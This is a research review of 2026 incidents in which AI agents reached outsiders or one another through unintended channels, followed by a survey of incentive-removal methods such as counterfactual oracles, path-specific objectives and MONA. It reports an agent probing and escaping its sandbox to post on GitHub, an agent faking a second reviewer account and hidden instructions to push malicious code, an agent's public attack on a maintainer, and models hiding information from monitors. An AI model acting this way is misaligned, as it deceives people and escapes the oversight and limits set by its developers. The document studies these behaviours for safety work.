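The shared prefix is weak evidence of a connection. A name that begins with "zz" goes to the end of an alphabetical list, where it is easy to find, so agents could have chosen it twice independently. An example in OpenAI's technical report is more suggestive. To illustrate the improvised channels it found in training, the company made up a message in which an agent answers one numbered question and asks for the answer to another, which is very close to what agents did on the wiki. The resemblance suggests that OpenAI had seen this kind of exchange in training, although the company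 does not say that the example came from training.

OpenAI could settle the matter by saying which models used the wiki and whether it trained them on the results. It has said that the two cases were unrelated, but that does not answer either question. If training did reward the exchanges in June, they could have contributed to the July incident even though no agent took part in both.

Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, planned to place a team of six at OpenAI for four months and publish a report on training incentives, which the August investigation had left out. Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to covertly subvert their developers' intentions. A model could learn to leave notes for other agents without any such aim, so a finding that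 training did not encourage covert subversion would not explain how the message boards arose.

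## Agents that posted publicly or pressed outsiders to get a task done

The agents on OpenAI's package store and the German wiki wrote mostly to one another. In three other cases from 2026, agents addressed people who had no part in their tasks. Unlike models trained on an audience's reactions, which earn reward by winning readers over, these agents had goals such as finishing a benchmark or fixing software. They addressed outsiders only because their work led them to.

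### A result posted to GitHub instead of Slack

In the mildest case, an agent published a useful result in the wrong place. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During an internal test, the model took on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better way to reduce the learning rate, which controls the size of each training adjustment.

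OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, and the model's sandbox blocked outside access, so GitHub was a prohibited channel. But the contest's instructions ask entrants to open a pull request (a public proposal to change a project's code) on GitHub, and the model followed those instructions. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and opened the pull request.

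OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other entrants had already read it. Six successive record-setting entries cite it, and the last needed 2,890 steps. One of the six came from another AI model, Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

Anyone can check the pull request and the citations on GitHub, but OpenAI is the only source for the Slack instruction and the hour spent on the sandbox.

OpenAI attributes this mainly to persistence. Its earlier models failed to find a weakness in the sandbox and gave up on the pull request. This suggests that they too had put the contest's instructions ahead of OpenAI's, and stayed off GitHub only because they couldn't reach it.

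OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. Forgetting could explain why the model ignored the Slack instruction. It explains the escape less well, because the model ran into the block and kept trying to get past it.

### A maintainer under pressure from two fake users

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a more serious case the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Each agent had to break into the simulated systems and retrieve a flag. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet:

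| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but had meant to authorise attacks only inside the simulated network. According to OpenAI's (2026) statement about Sol's part in the incident, the prompt named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope, but did not explain how they could use the internet. The agents were therefore allowed to use the internet, but the prompt did not mention using it to write to strangers.

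In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 searched GitHub and found a project called myNetwork. The agent wrongly concluded that the project was connected to its target because the developer's email address used a domain name it had already come across in its test environment, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent opened a pull request containing malicious code and pressed the maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, to accept it.

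Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the code and posted a warning. The agent edited the pull request to look harmless and argued with him. It then joined the discussion from a second account it had created, posing as a user of the software who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning from AISI's technical paper, reproduced in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), the agent planned to post the second account's comment a few minutes after the first account's so that it would look like independent feedback. The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification".

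The agent also emailed two developers under invented names, sent them files, and left hidden instructions for developers' AI coding assistants. Sol's two actions were milder and involved no messages to people. In one, it used a GitHub credential that another company's agent had left in public view.

Demir told Reuters, in a story that Carrier Management (2026) carried, that the replies made him doubt his own conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he said.

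His account is valuable because he is a witness from outside AISI. GitHub also confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms of service. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant. It planned an independent review by METR, but the review's scope was still undecided when AISI published its account.

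### Open internet access and disabled classifiers

AISI had also switched off the models' cyber classifiers, filters that developers use to block help with hacking. It does this to find out the most a model can do. The rates in the table don't apply to the public versions of these models, because those versions have the filters.

However, switching off a filter lets us see what a model does when nothing stops it, without giving the model a reason to deceive anyone. The filters would probably have made it harder for the agent to write malicious code, but they may be less useful against a polite comment from a made-up reviewer, which contains nothing that looks like hacking.

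Open internet access is much more common. People already run coding agents that have their own GitHub accounts and can post without asking permission. In the speedrun case, a model without internet access found a way to get it.

The task may matter more than either condition. AISI asked its agents to act as attackers, and attackers deceive people. An agent asked to sort invoices has much less use for a fake reviewer. In some runs, AISI also gave the agents the wrong prompt, which led them to believe they couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. The wrong prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed.

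AISI is also unsure whether the agent knew the people were real. The agent's reasoning referred at some points to the real world and at others to a test. If it thought Demir was part of the exercise, the episode is weaker evidence that it would knowingly deceive a person, though Demir would have received the same messages either way.

### An attack on a volunteer who turned down an agent's code

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun sent the project a minor performance improvement. Willison (2026) writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the code was clearly AI-generated and that Shambaugh closed the pull request. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice.

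In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the agent's post as an 1,100-word rant meant to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting its code. The agent later published an apology but left the original post online. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for operating autonomous agents.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement that nobody has verified, the operator called the project a social experiment and described these instructions:

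- Find bugs in open-source scientific software, fix them and open pull requests.
- Check for mentions on GitHub and respond to them.
- Blog frequently about the work and document its dealings with people on GitHub.

When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The blog was therefore a permitted channel, and a post about a rejected pull request was the sort of thing the agent was told to write.

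The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and includes the lines "Don't stand down" and "Call things out". It forbids the agent to be "an asshole" or to leak private information, and says everything else is "fair game". Shambaugh finds the file remarkably tame. It contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

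In the statement, the operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. Between those two denials, the operator writes, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests that a "not" is missing, but the case depends on whether the operator gave the agent those instructions.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it or prompted it in an ordinary chat.

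### The objective, the instructions or a person

An agent might contact outsiders because doing so serves its objective, because its instructions don't rule it out, because a person told it to, or for more than one of these reasons.

The AISI case has the best evidence that the messages served the objective. The agent used a fake reviewer to try to get the malicious code accepted, because it believed acceptance would give it control of a system in the simulated network. That belief was wrong, so success would have brought it no closer to the flag. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn about a scorer also acted on a mistaken belief.

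The objective explains less of the model's behaviour in the speedrun case. Entrants compete on the number of training steps, which a pull request does not reduce. The pull request only helped the model meet the contest's rules for submitting a result, so it matters whether the model treated those rules as part of its task.

The public attack on Shambaugh might have pressured him to accept the code. But the agent also had a standing instruction to blog about its work and a personality file that encouraged it to push back, so it could have written the post without expecting to gain anything. To apply Kenton and colleagues' test for directed influence, researchers would give the same agent a rejection that nobody can reverse and see whether it still writes the attack. An exact repeat is unlikely because the operator switched between models from several companies and has not released full logs.

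A later experiment by AISI is the best evidence that instructions matter. Sarah Gooding of the security company Socket describes it in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, drawing on the document that OpenAI published alongside the model. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in which other models simulated the results of everything it did, and it could not reach any real person or network.

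When the instructions did not say whether Astra could use the internet, it attacked simulated open-source projects outside its task in 60 of 499 runs (12%). Some of these attacks involved fake identities. When the instructions prohibited internet access, Astra attacked such projects in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). The challenges were equally hard in both conditions, so the prohibition probably caused the thirtyfold drop.

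This doesn't mean that Astra misunderstood what its instructions allowed. In a subset of runs that AISI selected as more likely to produce violations, Astra always considered in its written reasoning what was in scope. It tried to ask for permission 81% of the time, which shows that in those cases it had noticed the answer could be no. It went ahead after receiving only automated messages 27% of the time.

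This explanation only partly fits the speedrun case. The model had conflicting instructions, but "only to Slack" was clear, and the sandbox had the same restriction. Models can also be given false information rather than incomplete information. In a separate incident that OpenAI disclosed, the testing company Irregular told models that they had no internet access when, by mistake, they did. The fictional target in one test happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one.

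The possibility that a person was behind the messages is serious only in Shambaugh's case. AISI and OpenAI ran their own agents and could read the records, and neither reports that anyone asked for the messages.

Shambaugh's evidence for autonomy includes the speed of the research and writing, the factual errors, a style typical of AI, and 59 hours of continuous activity from the pull request to the apology. These are good reasons to think that software wrote the post, but they do little to rule out a one-line order from the operator, because the software would then have written the same kind of post just as fast.

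The evidence against such an order is weaker, consisting mainly of the operator's denial and the agent's comments that corrective guidance came only afterwards. The agent also published a version of its personality file that matched the operator's except for some missing lines at the end, but the operator could post to the same blog, so the match doesn't independently confirm the operator's version. The evidence for an order includes the operator staying anonymous and keeping the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh's 20% estimate for such an order seems reasonable, and so would a somewhat higher one.

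An operator can also be responsible for an attack without ordering it. Some lines in the personality file are misspelled and sound human, while others read like AI writing, and OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it. The operator claims not to know when "Don't stand down" appeared. Shambaugh thinks it most likely that the operator wrote several of the lines, the agent added others, and the operator paid little attention.

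### Why a case is not a rate

The Shambaugh and speedrun cases, like the laboratory anecdotes, do not show how often agents behave this way. Nobody has counted the agents that accepted the rejection of their code, and OpenAI does not say how many times it ran its model on the speedrun.

AISI reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Several of the nine runs may therefore trace back to one agent's idea, so 21% is a poor guide to how often an agent would take such actions by itself.

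The lack of incidents in the other five models is also weak evidence. If AISI divided the 44 runs evenly among them, each model had about nine. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would have about a 12% chance of completing nine independent runs without an incident.

AISI reviewed all 122 runs, not only the ones that had attracted attention. But it reviewed this evaluation because an alarm had gone off. Its past evaluations, which it has begun to audit, might have a much lower rate or contain incidents that nobody noticed at the time.

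The Astra experiment avoids most of these problems because AISI chose the number of runs before any incident and changed one instruction at a time. In a further evaluation published on 28 September, AISI (2026) found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. However, Astra often recognised that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked because it thought nothing was real, these rates overstate how often it would attack real networks. AISI is running follow-up experiments, and warns that other models have called real environments simulated and then taken unauthorised actions in them.

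## Removing the incentive or the channel: proposals and tests

Astra rarely attacked simulated outside projects once its instructions prohibited internet access, but designers can prohibit only the channels they have thought of. Several researchers have therefore tried to change how an agent earns its score, so that it gains nothing from using a channel even if nobody has prohibited it. They have tested these ideas mostly in toy simulations.

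### Scores that ignore a channel

One approach is to calculate the agent's score as though its action had no effect on some chosen quantity. Chris Olah came up with this idea, and Jessica Taylor, in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), helped to formalise it. Let B be the quantity to ignore and C the outcome that matters. If d and d′ are two ways of choosing an action, possibly at random, then

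v_d(d′) = E[U(C)],

where B results from an action chosen by d, while C results from that B and a separate action chosen by d′. Choosing by d is optimal if no alternative d′ would score better with B left as d makes it.

Let B be the price of the shares the trader might write about, and suppose its research pays off through other shares. If the trader posts its rumour, the price averages $10.50. With the price held there, the trader would score $200 more by doing research, so posting is not optimal. If it does research, the price stays at $10. With the price held at $10, switching to the rumour would lose the $200 and gain nothing, so research is the only optimal choice.

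The designer does not need to know about the forum, because a score that excludes the trader's effect on the price does so whether the trader posts, emails a journalist or places large orders. Mizuta's simulated trader is some evidence for this, because it stopped manipulating prices once they no longer responded to its orders. But the designer has to specify that effects on the price are excluded. The score would not exclude gains from altering the broker's records, which would raise the portfolio's value without moving any price. Taylor also warns that B will be difficult to define precisely in practice.

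The formula can produce strange behaviour. In Taylor's main example, an agent has four options:

- Shut down.
- Press its own shutdown button, then shut down.
- Make 10 paperclips, which leads people to press the button.
- Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips.

If nobody presses the button, the agent scores one point per paperclip. If the button is pressed, the agent scores 10 for shutting down immediately, 5 if it pressed the button itself and 0 for making paperclips. An ordinary optimiser would destroy the button and make nine paperclips, scoring 9.

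Taylor's agent leaves the button alone, because with the button's state held fixed, destroying it only reduces the number of paperclips by one. However, the agent's optimal choice is to toss a coin between shutting down and making 10 paperclips. The button is then pressed half the time, and each option has a calculated score of 5. The agent's real score is always 0, because when it shuts down, nobody has pressed the button and there are no paperclips to count, and when it makes paperclips, somebody presses the button and the paperclips don't count.

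A comment under the post points out that the agent also ignores evidence about B, not just its own influence on B. If a coin toss decides whether people will press the button, the agent can watch the coin land and still act as though it had learned nothing. A trader with this flaw might see news of a company's bankruptcy and keep the shares.

### Oracles that earn nothing when people read their answers

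*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers an oracle, an AI that can act only by answering questions. As a worst case, the paper assumes that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, and that the oracle would choose this answer if it could gain by doing so.

Their counterfactual oracle occasionally has its answer hidden from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automated system then waits to see what happens and scores the answer. In all other cases, the oracle receives nothing and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is

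R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the answer and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle does best by reporting the value of F that it expects if nobody reads its answer.

In the earlier bank example, the highest-scoring forecast helped to cause a run. A counterfactual oracle could not raise its score that way. It would report how likely a run would be if there were no forecast.

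Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the companies earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If the forecast is published, a company earns 70% of what it would have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 if the network's published forecast is 6. A network that learned from published forecasts would move towards 10.5, the only forecast for this company that would match its profit after publication.

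The network learned only from erased answers. Its error on those answers fell to zero, but its error on published answers did not, because it was still forecasting what companies would earn if its answer were not published.

Whether this is a drawback depends on the question. An investor wants to know what the company will actually earn, but someone who asks about future accidents wants to know what will happen if nobody acts, so that they can prevent them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about risks, where the best predictions are often those that lead people to prevent the predicted event.

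The oracle also learns slowly. If, hypothetically, 1% of answers are erased, it takes 50,000 questions to produce 500 training examples. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the agent uses for planning. This avoids withholding real answers, but the agent's forecasts are only as good as that model.

The designer needs a question whose answer a machine can check even when the oracle's forecast has been erased before anyone reads it. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useless unless someone also tests the treatment after an erasure. Nobody may put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

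Within these limits, the design covers anything readers might do with an answer, including reactions nobody foresaw. It does not cover routes that bypass the answer, such as a flaw in the automated scorer. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* adds that the counterfactuals that developers have some idea how to implement are less safe than some that they do not know how to implement.

### Path-specific objectives

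An oracle only answers questions, but a recommender or trader acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the idea of ignoring a channel to agents like these.

They divide the world into a robust part and a delicate part. A delicate state is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence; a person's political beliefs might be an example. The agent then chooses the action a that maximises

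U(π, a, Z_ā),

where π is the policy it expects to follow afterwards and Z_ā is the course the delicate state would have taken if the agent had chosen a default action ā. The rest of the world responds to the agent's actual choice.

Everitt and colleagues used the same substitution to define an instrumental control incentive. Here the score always uses the substituted value, so the agent cannot gain by changing the delicate state.

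In the "barging" example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path takes too long and earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into the river. A standard agent pushes the person and collects 10. The path-specific agent calculates its score as though the person stayed on the path, so it values the short path at nothing and takes the long one.

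Subtracting 11 points for pushing people would work in this example because pushing is clearly bad and easy to describe. Farquhar and colleagues intend their method for cases where nobody can write down the right penalty.

Unlike Taylor's agent, the path-specific agent can respond to what it sees, so it does use the short path if the person falls into the river for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by making the agent choose at random 10% of the time. Sometimes it pushed the person by accident and then took the short path, which raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43. With the 11-point penalty included, it averaged 0.9, compared with −1 for the standard agent.

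They then tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, treating users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust. They changed only the score that population-based training used to decide which recommenders to copy. The new score measured how well each recommender would have done if users' interests had taken one of three courses:

- The interests stayed as they were at the start.
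- Each user's favourite type of article became slightly more popular with them at every step.
- The interests changed as they would have under random recommendations.

Over 100 random seeds, all three versions reduced the drift in users' interests, and the third did slightly better. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. Loyalty continued to change as before. Farquhar and colleagues wanted this, because they consider it acceptable to win loyalty with good service. Someone worried about a recommender that drives away unpredictable users would want to treat loyalty as delicate too.

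Removing the incentive did not make the system safe. The users' interests still drifted, and some drift occurred even when recommendations were random. The simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, so an accurate recommender that repeats the same topics changes their interests whether or not it has an incentive to.

Farquhar and colleagues call the missing condition stability. A state is stable if influence that isn't aimed at it is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut when used as a mallet. They suggest that political preferences might be stable, since these already withstand influence from many directions. The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, because the feed changed some users' opinions and nobody has shown that it was optimised to do so.

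The method is also hard to apply, because the designer must decide what counts as delicate, observe at least part of it and estimate what would have happened to it without the agent's influence. For effects over more than one step, the designer generally cannot make this last estimate from experiments alone, but can make it with a simulation. If a share price rises by 10% after a rumour, nobody can rerun the week to see how much it would have risen anyway. Freezing all prices at Monday's level removes the need for an estimate, but then the trader also earns nothing by correctly predicting which shares will rise.

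As with Taylor's formula, the agent gains nothing from an unlisted channel if the channel works through a delicate state the designer has listed. If the designer has listed users' interests but not their habits, a recommender would not benefit from discovering a new way to change those interests, but it might benefit from discovering how to make users check the app out of habit.

### Moving learners between environments

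In context swapping, Krueger and colleagues train several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and move every learner to a different copy after each step. If a learner sacrifices immediate reward to improve its environment, the benefit goes to the next learner placed there. The method does not require a list of delicate states.

The prisoner's dilemma described earlier shows why this works. Suppose one agent always cooperates and another always defects. If each stays in its own copy of the game, the cooperator earns more, and population-based training copies the cooperator. If they swap places after every round, the cooperator always arrives in a copy where the defector has just played and earns −1, while the defector earns ½. Selection then favours defection, the behaviour the test is meant to produce.

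Swapping reduced failures in both unit tests almost to the level of ordinary training, except with small populations and short intervals, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also stopped Q-learning agents, in every run, from settling into cooperation.

Swapping did not work in the news simulation. The copies began with identical users but diverged as each group responded to different recommendations. The best recommendations for one group could then be wrong for the next, and Krueger and colleagues consider swapping unsuitable for this environment. It slowed learning when they trained without population-based selection, and it made no noticeable difference to how much users changed when they trained with selection.

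A second problem, according to Farquhar and colleagues, is that learners eventually return to copies they have visited before, so swapping weakens the incentive to invest in a copy but does not remove it. In their runs, swapping at first reduced drift because the recommenders learned more slowly. Later, the variety of users made the recommenders more accurate, and drift ended up greater than without swapping.

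Context swapping requires several similar environments that do not affect one another. It can then remove the reward for any lasting change within an environment, including changes made through channels nobody has considered. It does not help if a learner benefits from a change within the same step, or if learners can pass something from one environment to another, as OpenAI's test agents did through their package store.

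### Limiting the horizon, and MONA

A simpler way to remove the reward for long-term influence is to train the learner to maximise only its next reward. But this can fail under population-based training, and some harmful influence increases the next reward. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks today but makes users lose trust in the recommender. A myopic recommender will always choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it. The paper concludes that changing the horizon alone is not guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

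Purely myopic training also leaves an agent with no reason to do anything that pays off later, such as research. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this with a method whose name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step, an overseer judges how useful the agent's action is likely to be in future, and the agent maximises

r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. Later rewards do not count. The overseer can be a person, a model or a team that spends weeks on its assessment, but must not base its approval on what actually happened after the action.

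Suppose the trader posts its rumour on Monday and the price rises on Wednesday. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the post with Wednesday's gain. With daily steps, MONA credits it only with the overseer's Monday rating of it. The overseer can make research the better choice by approving of it, even without recognising the post as manipulation. But if each step lasted a week, the price rise would count as an immediate reward and MONA would not help.

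Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control the current state and reward, including the overseer's approval, so it may learn to make a bad action sound good.

MONA was tested in three environments. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received a reward for valid, correct tests, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote tests that were correct but trivial to pass, such as a set in which every test had the same answer. The model trained with MONA wrote code that did worse on its own tests but better on a separate set of good ones.

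The second environment involved a hidden message from the model to itself at a later step. The model first rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan after seeing only the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality.

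With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and raised doubts about an English applicant whose finances were identical. Its decisions became more accurate than they could have been without knowing nationality, and it almost never triggered a penalty. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. The same change had almost no effect on the MONA model, which had reached roughly the best score possible without that information.

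In the third environment, a simulated agent was supposed to push one of two blocks into a hole in view of a camera. With a long horizon, it blocked the camera and pushed in both blocks for a double reward. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, it pushed in one block as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to perform well, but could still do so without blocking the camera.

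Approval that depends on outcomes can undo these benefits. In the loan task, the researchers approved each summary according to how well a frozen copy of the decision-maker performed when given it. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the copy responded to tone. A developer who trains several MONA agents and keeps the one with the best results might similarly reintroduce the incentive.

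Agents trained with MONA almost by definition collect less measured reward than agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and they cannot easily learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues think that AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA. They do not recommend MONA for today's systems and suggest better monitoring first. The language-model tests had only two steps each, so they are weak evidence about agents that run for days.

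The designer has to divide the task into steps that the overseer can evaluate reliably. MONA then removes the incentive to use unlisted channels whose benefits arrive in later steps, but not those whose benefits arrive within a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. MONA stops this stage of training from rewarding a habit that the model acquired elsewhere, but it does not remove the habit.

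### Why no general rule picks out acceptable influence

All these methods would be easier to apply if designers could reward good influence and penalise bad influence directly. Carroll and colleagues examine whether a mathematical objective can do this when people's preferences change.

In one of their examples, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later exposure +100. After three exposures the total is +100, so an AI that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him. The original Bob would want the AI never to show him the theories, but the converted Bob would want it always to do so.

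Most readers will side with the original Bob. But the same numbers could fit a reluctant piano pupil whose teacher persists until the pupil loves playing, and many people would side with the pupil's later self. Any rule based only on the ratings and how they change must treat Bob and the pupil alike. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure sometimes cannot determine which influence is acceptable.

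They compare eight objectives and find that each either allows undesirable influence or can be too cautious to be useful:

| How the objective judges the AI's actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| By the person's preferences at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| By their final preferences | Gives their earlier views no weight |
| By their initial preferences | Can lock them into views they would outgrow |
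| By the preferences they would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping them improve beyond that |
| By their preferences at each moment, with no influence allowed | May permit little except doing nothing |
| By the immediate reward only | Permits clickbait and limits what the AI can do |
| By one set of preferences considered correct | Somebody has to choose that set |
| By all the preferences they could come to have, each of which must accept the AI's policy | May permit nothing except doing nothing |

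Path-specific objectives resemble the fourth row. Carroll and colleagues show that this approach can still encourage harmful influence, using an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If left alone, he never tries and keeps his ambition. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he hates it once he starts.

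These are toy examples, and the failure of eight objectives does not prove that other objectives would fail too. The comparison between Bob and the pupil is the stronger argument, because it applies to any objective based only on the ratings and how they change. A designer could add information, such as whether the AI deceived Bob, but would first have to decide that deception matters. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI systems can still make acceptable trade-offs, since people often help one another without a general theory of how to do it.

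### Prohibition and restricted access

Prohibition targets the behaviour itself, so it can also cover influence that doesn't benefit the agent. It works only if the designer can describe the behaviour in advance and the agent complies.

Agents often do not comply with instructions or restrictions. Models trained on an audience's choices invented figures despite an instruction to be faithful to the facts, and agents with read-only web access found ways to post on a wiki. A broad prohibition, such as one on all internet use, can cover sites that nobody listed, but it also blocks useful actions. A narrow one encourages the agent to look for something the prohibition doesn't cover.

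Developers can enforce a prohibition with a monitor, but penalising the agent for alarms during training may teach it to avoid detection. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by emailing ransomware. A scanner would probably catch the malicious code at first. If ordinary reinforcement learning then penalised every alarm, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner missed it.

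In the loan experiment, the monitor probably did not teach the model to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in its tone. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

Restricting access, by contrast, does not depend on the agent's cooperation. A designer who blocks particular sites must know which ones to block. Allowing only a short list also blocks channels the designer has never heard of, as long as the block holds, but the designer still needs to know how much information the permitted channels can carry.

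Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, takes this to an extreme by choosing its answer from a short list that people have checked. If the list has 32 entries, each answer carries five bits of information. But two answers can form 1,024 combinations, which nobody has checked. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the oracle to optimise only its next answer. They also warn against running a second oracle before the first has received its reward, because each could give half of a dangerous message.

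Few practical tools have such a clear limit. For example, a single directory name of 20 lowercase letters in OpenAI's package store could carry 94 bits.

Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers does not prevent self-fulfilling predictions either. If people ask it which of 32 shares will rise most and then buy the one it names, it can do best by naming the share their purchases will push up most. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it. The designer must again know how people will react, which is not necessary with the counterfactual oracle.

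Developers can combine restricted access with training that removes the reward for getting around it. Under MONA, training would reward a search for sandbox weaknesses, like the search that led to the GitHub post, only if the overseer approved of the individual steps. This training might also make the model less persistent on difficult tasks, which could deter developers from using it.
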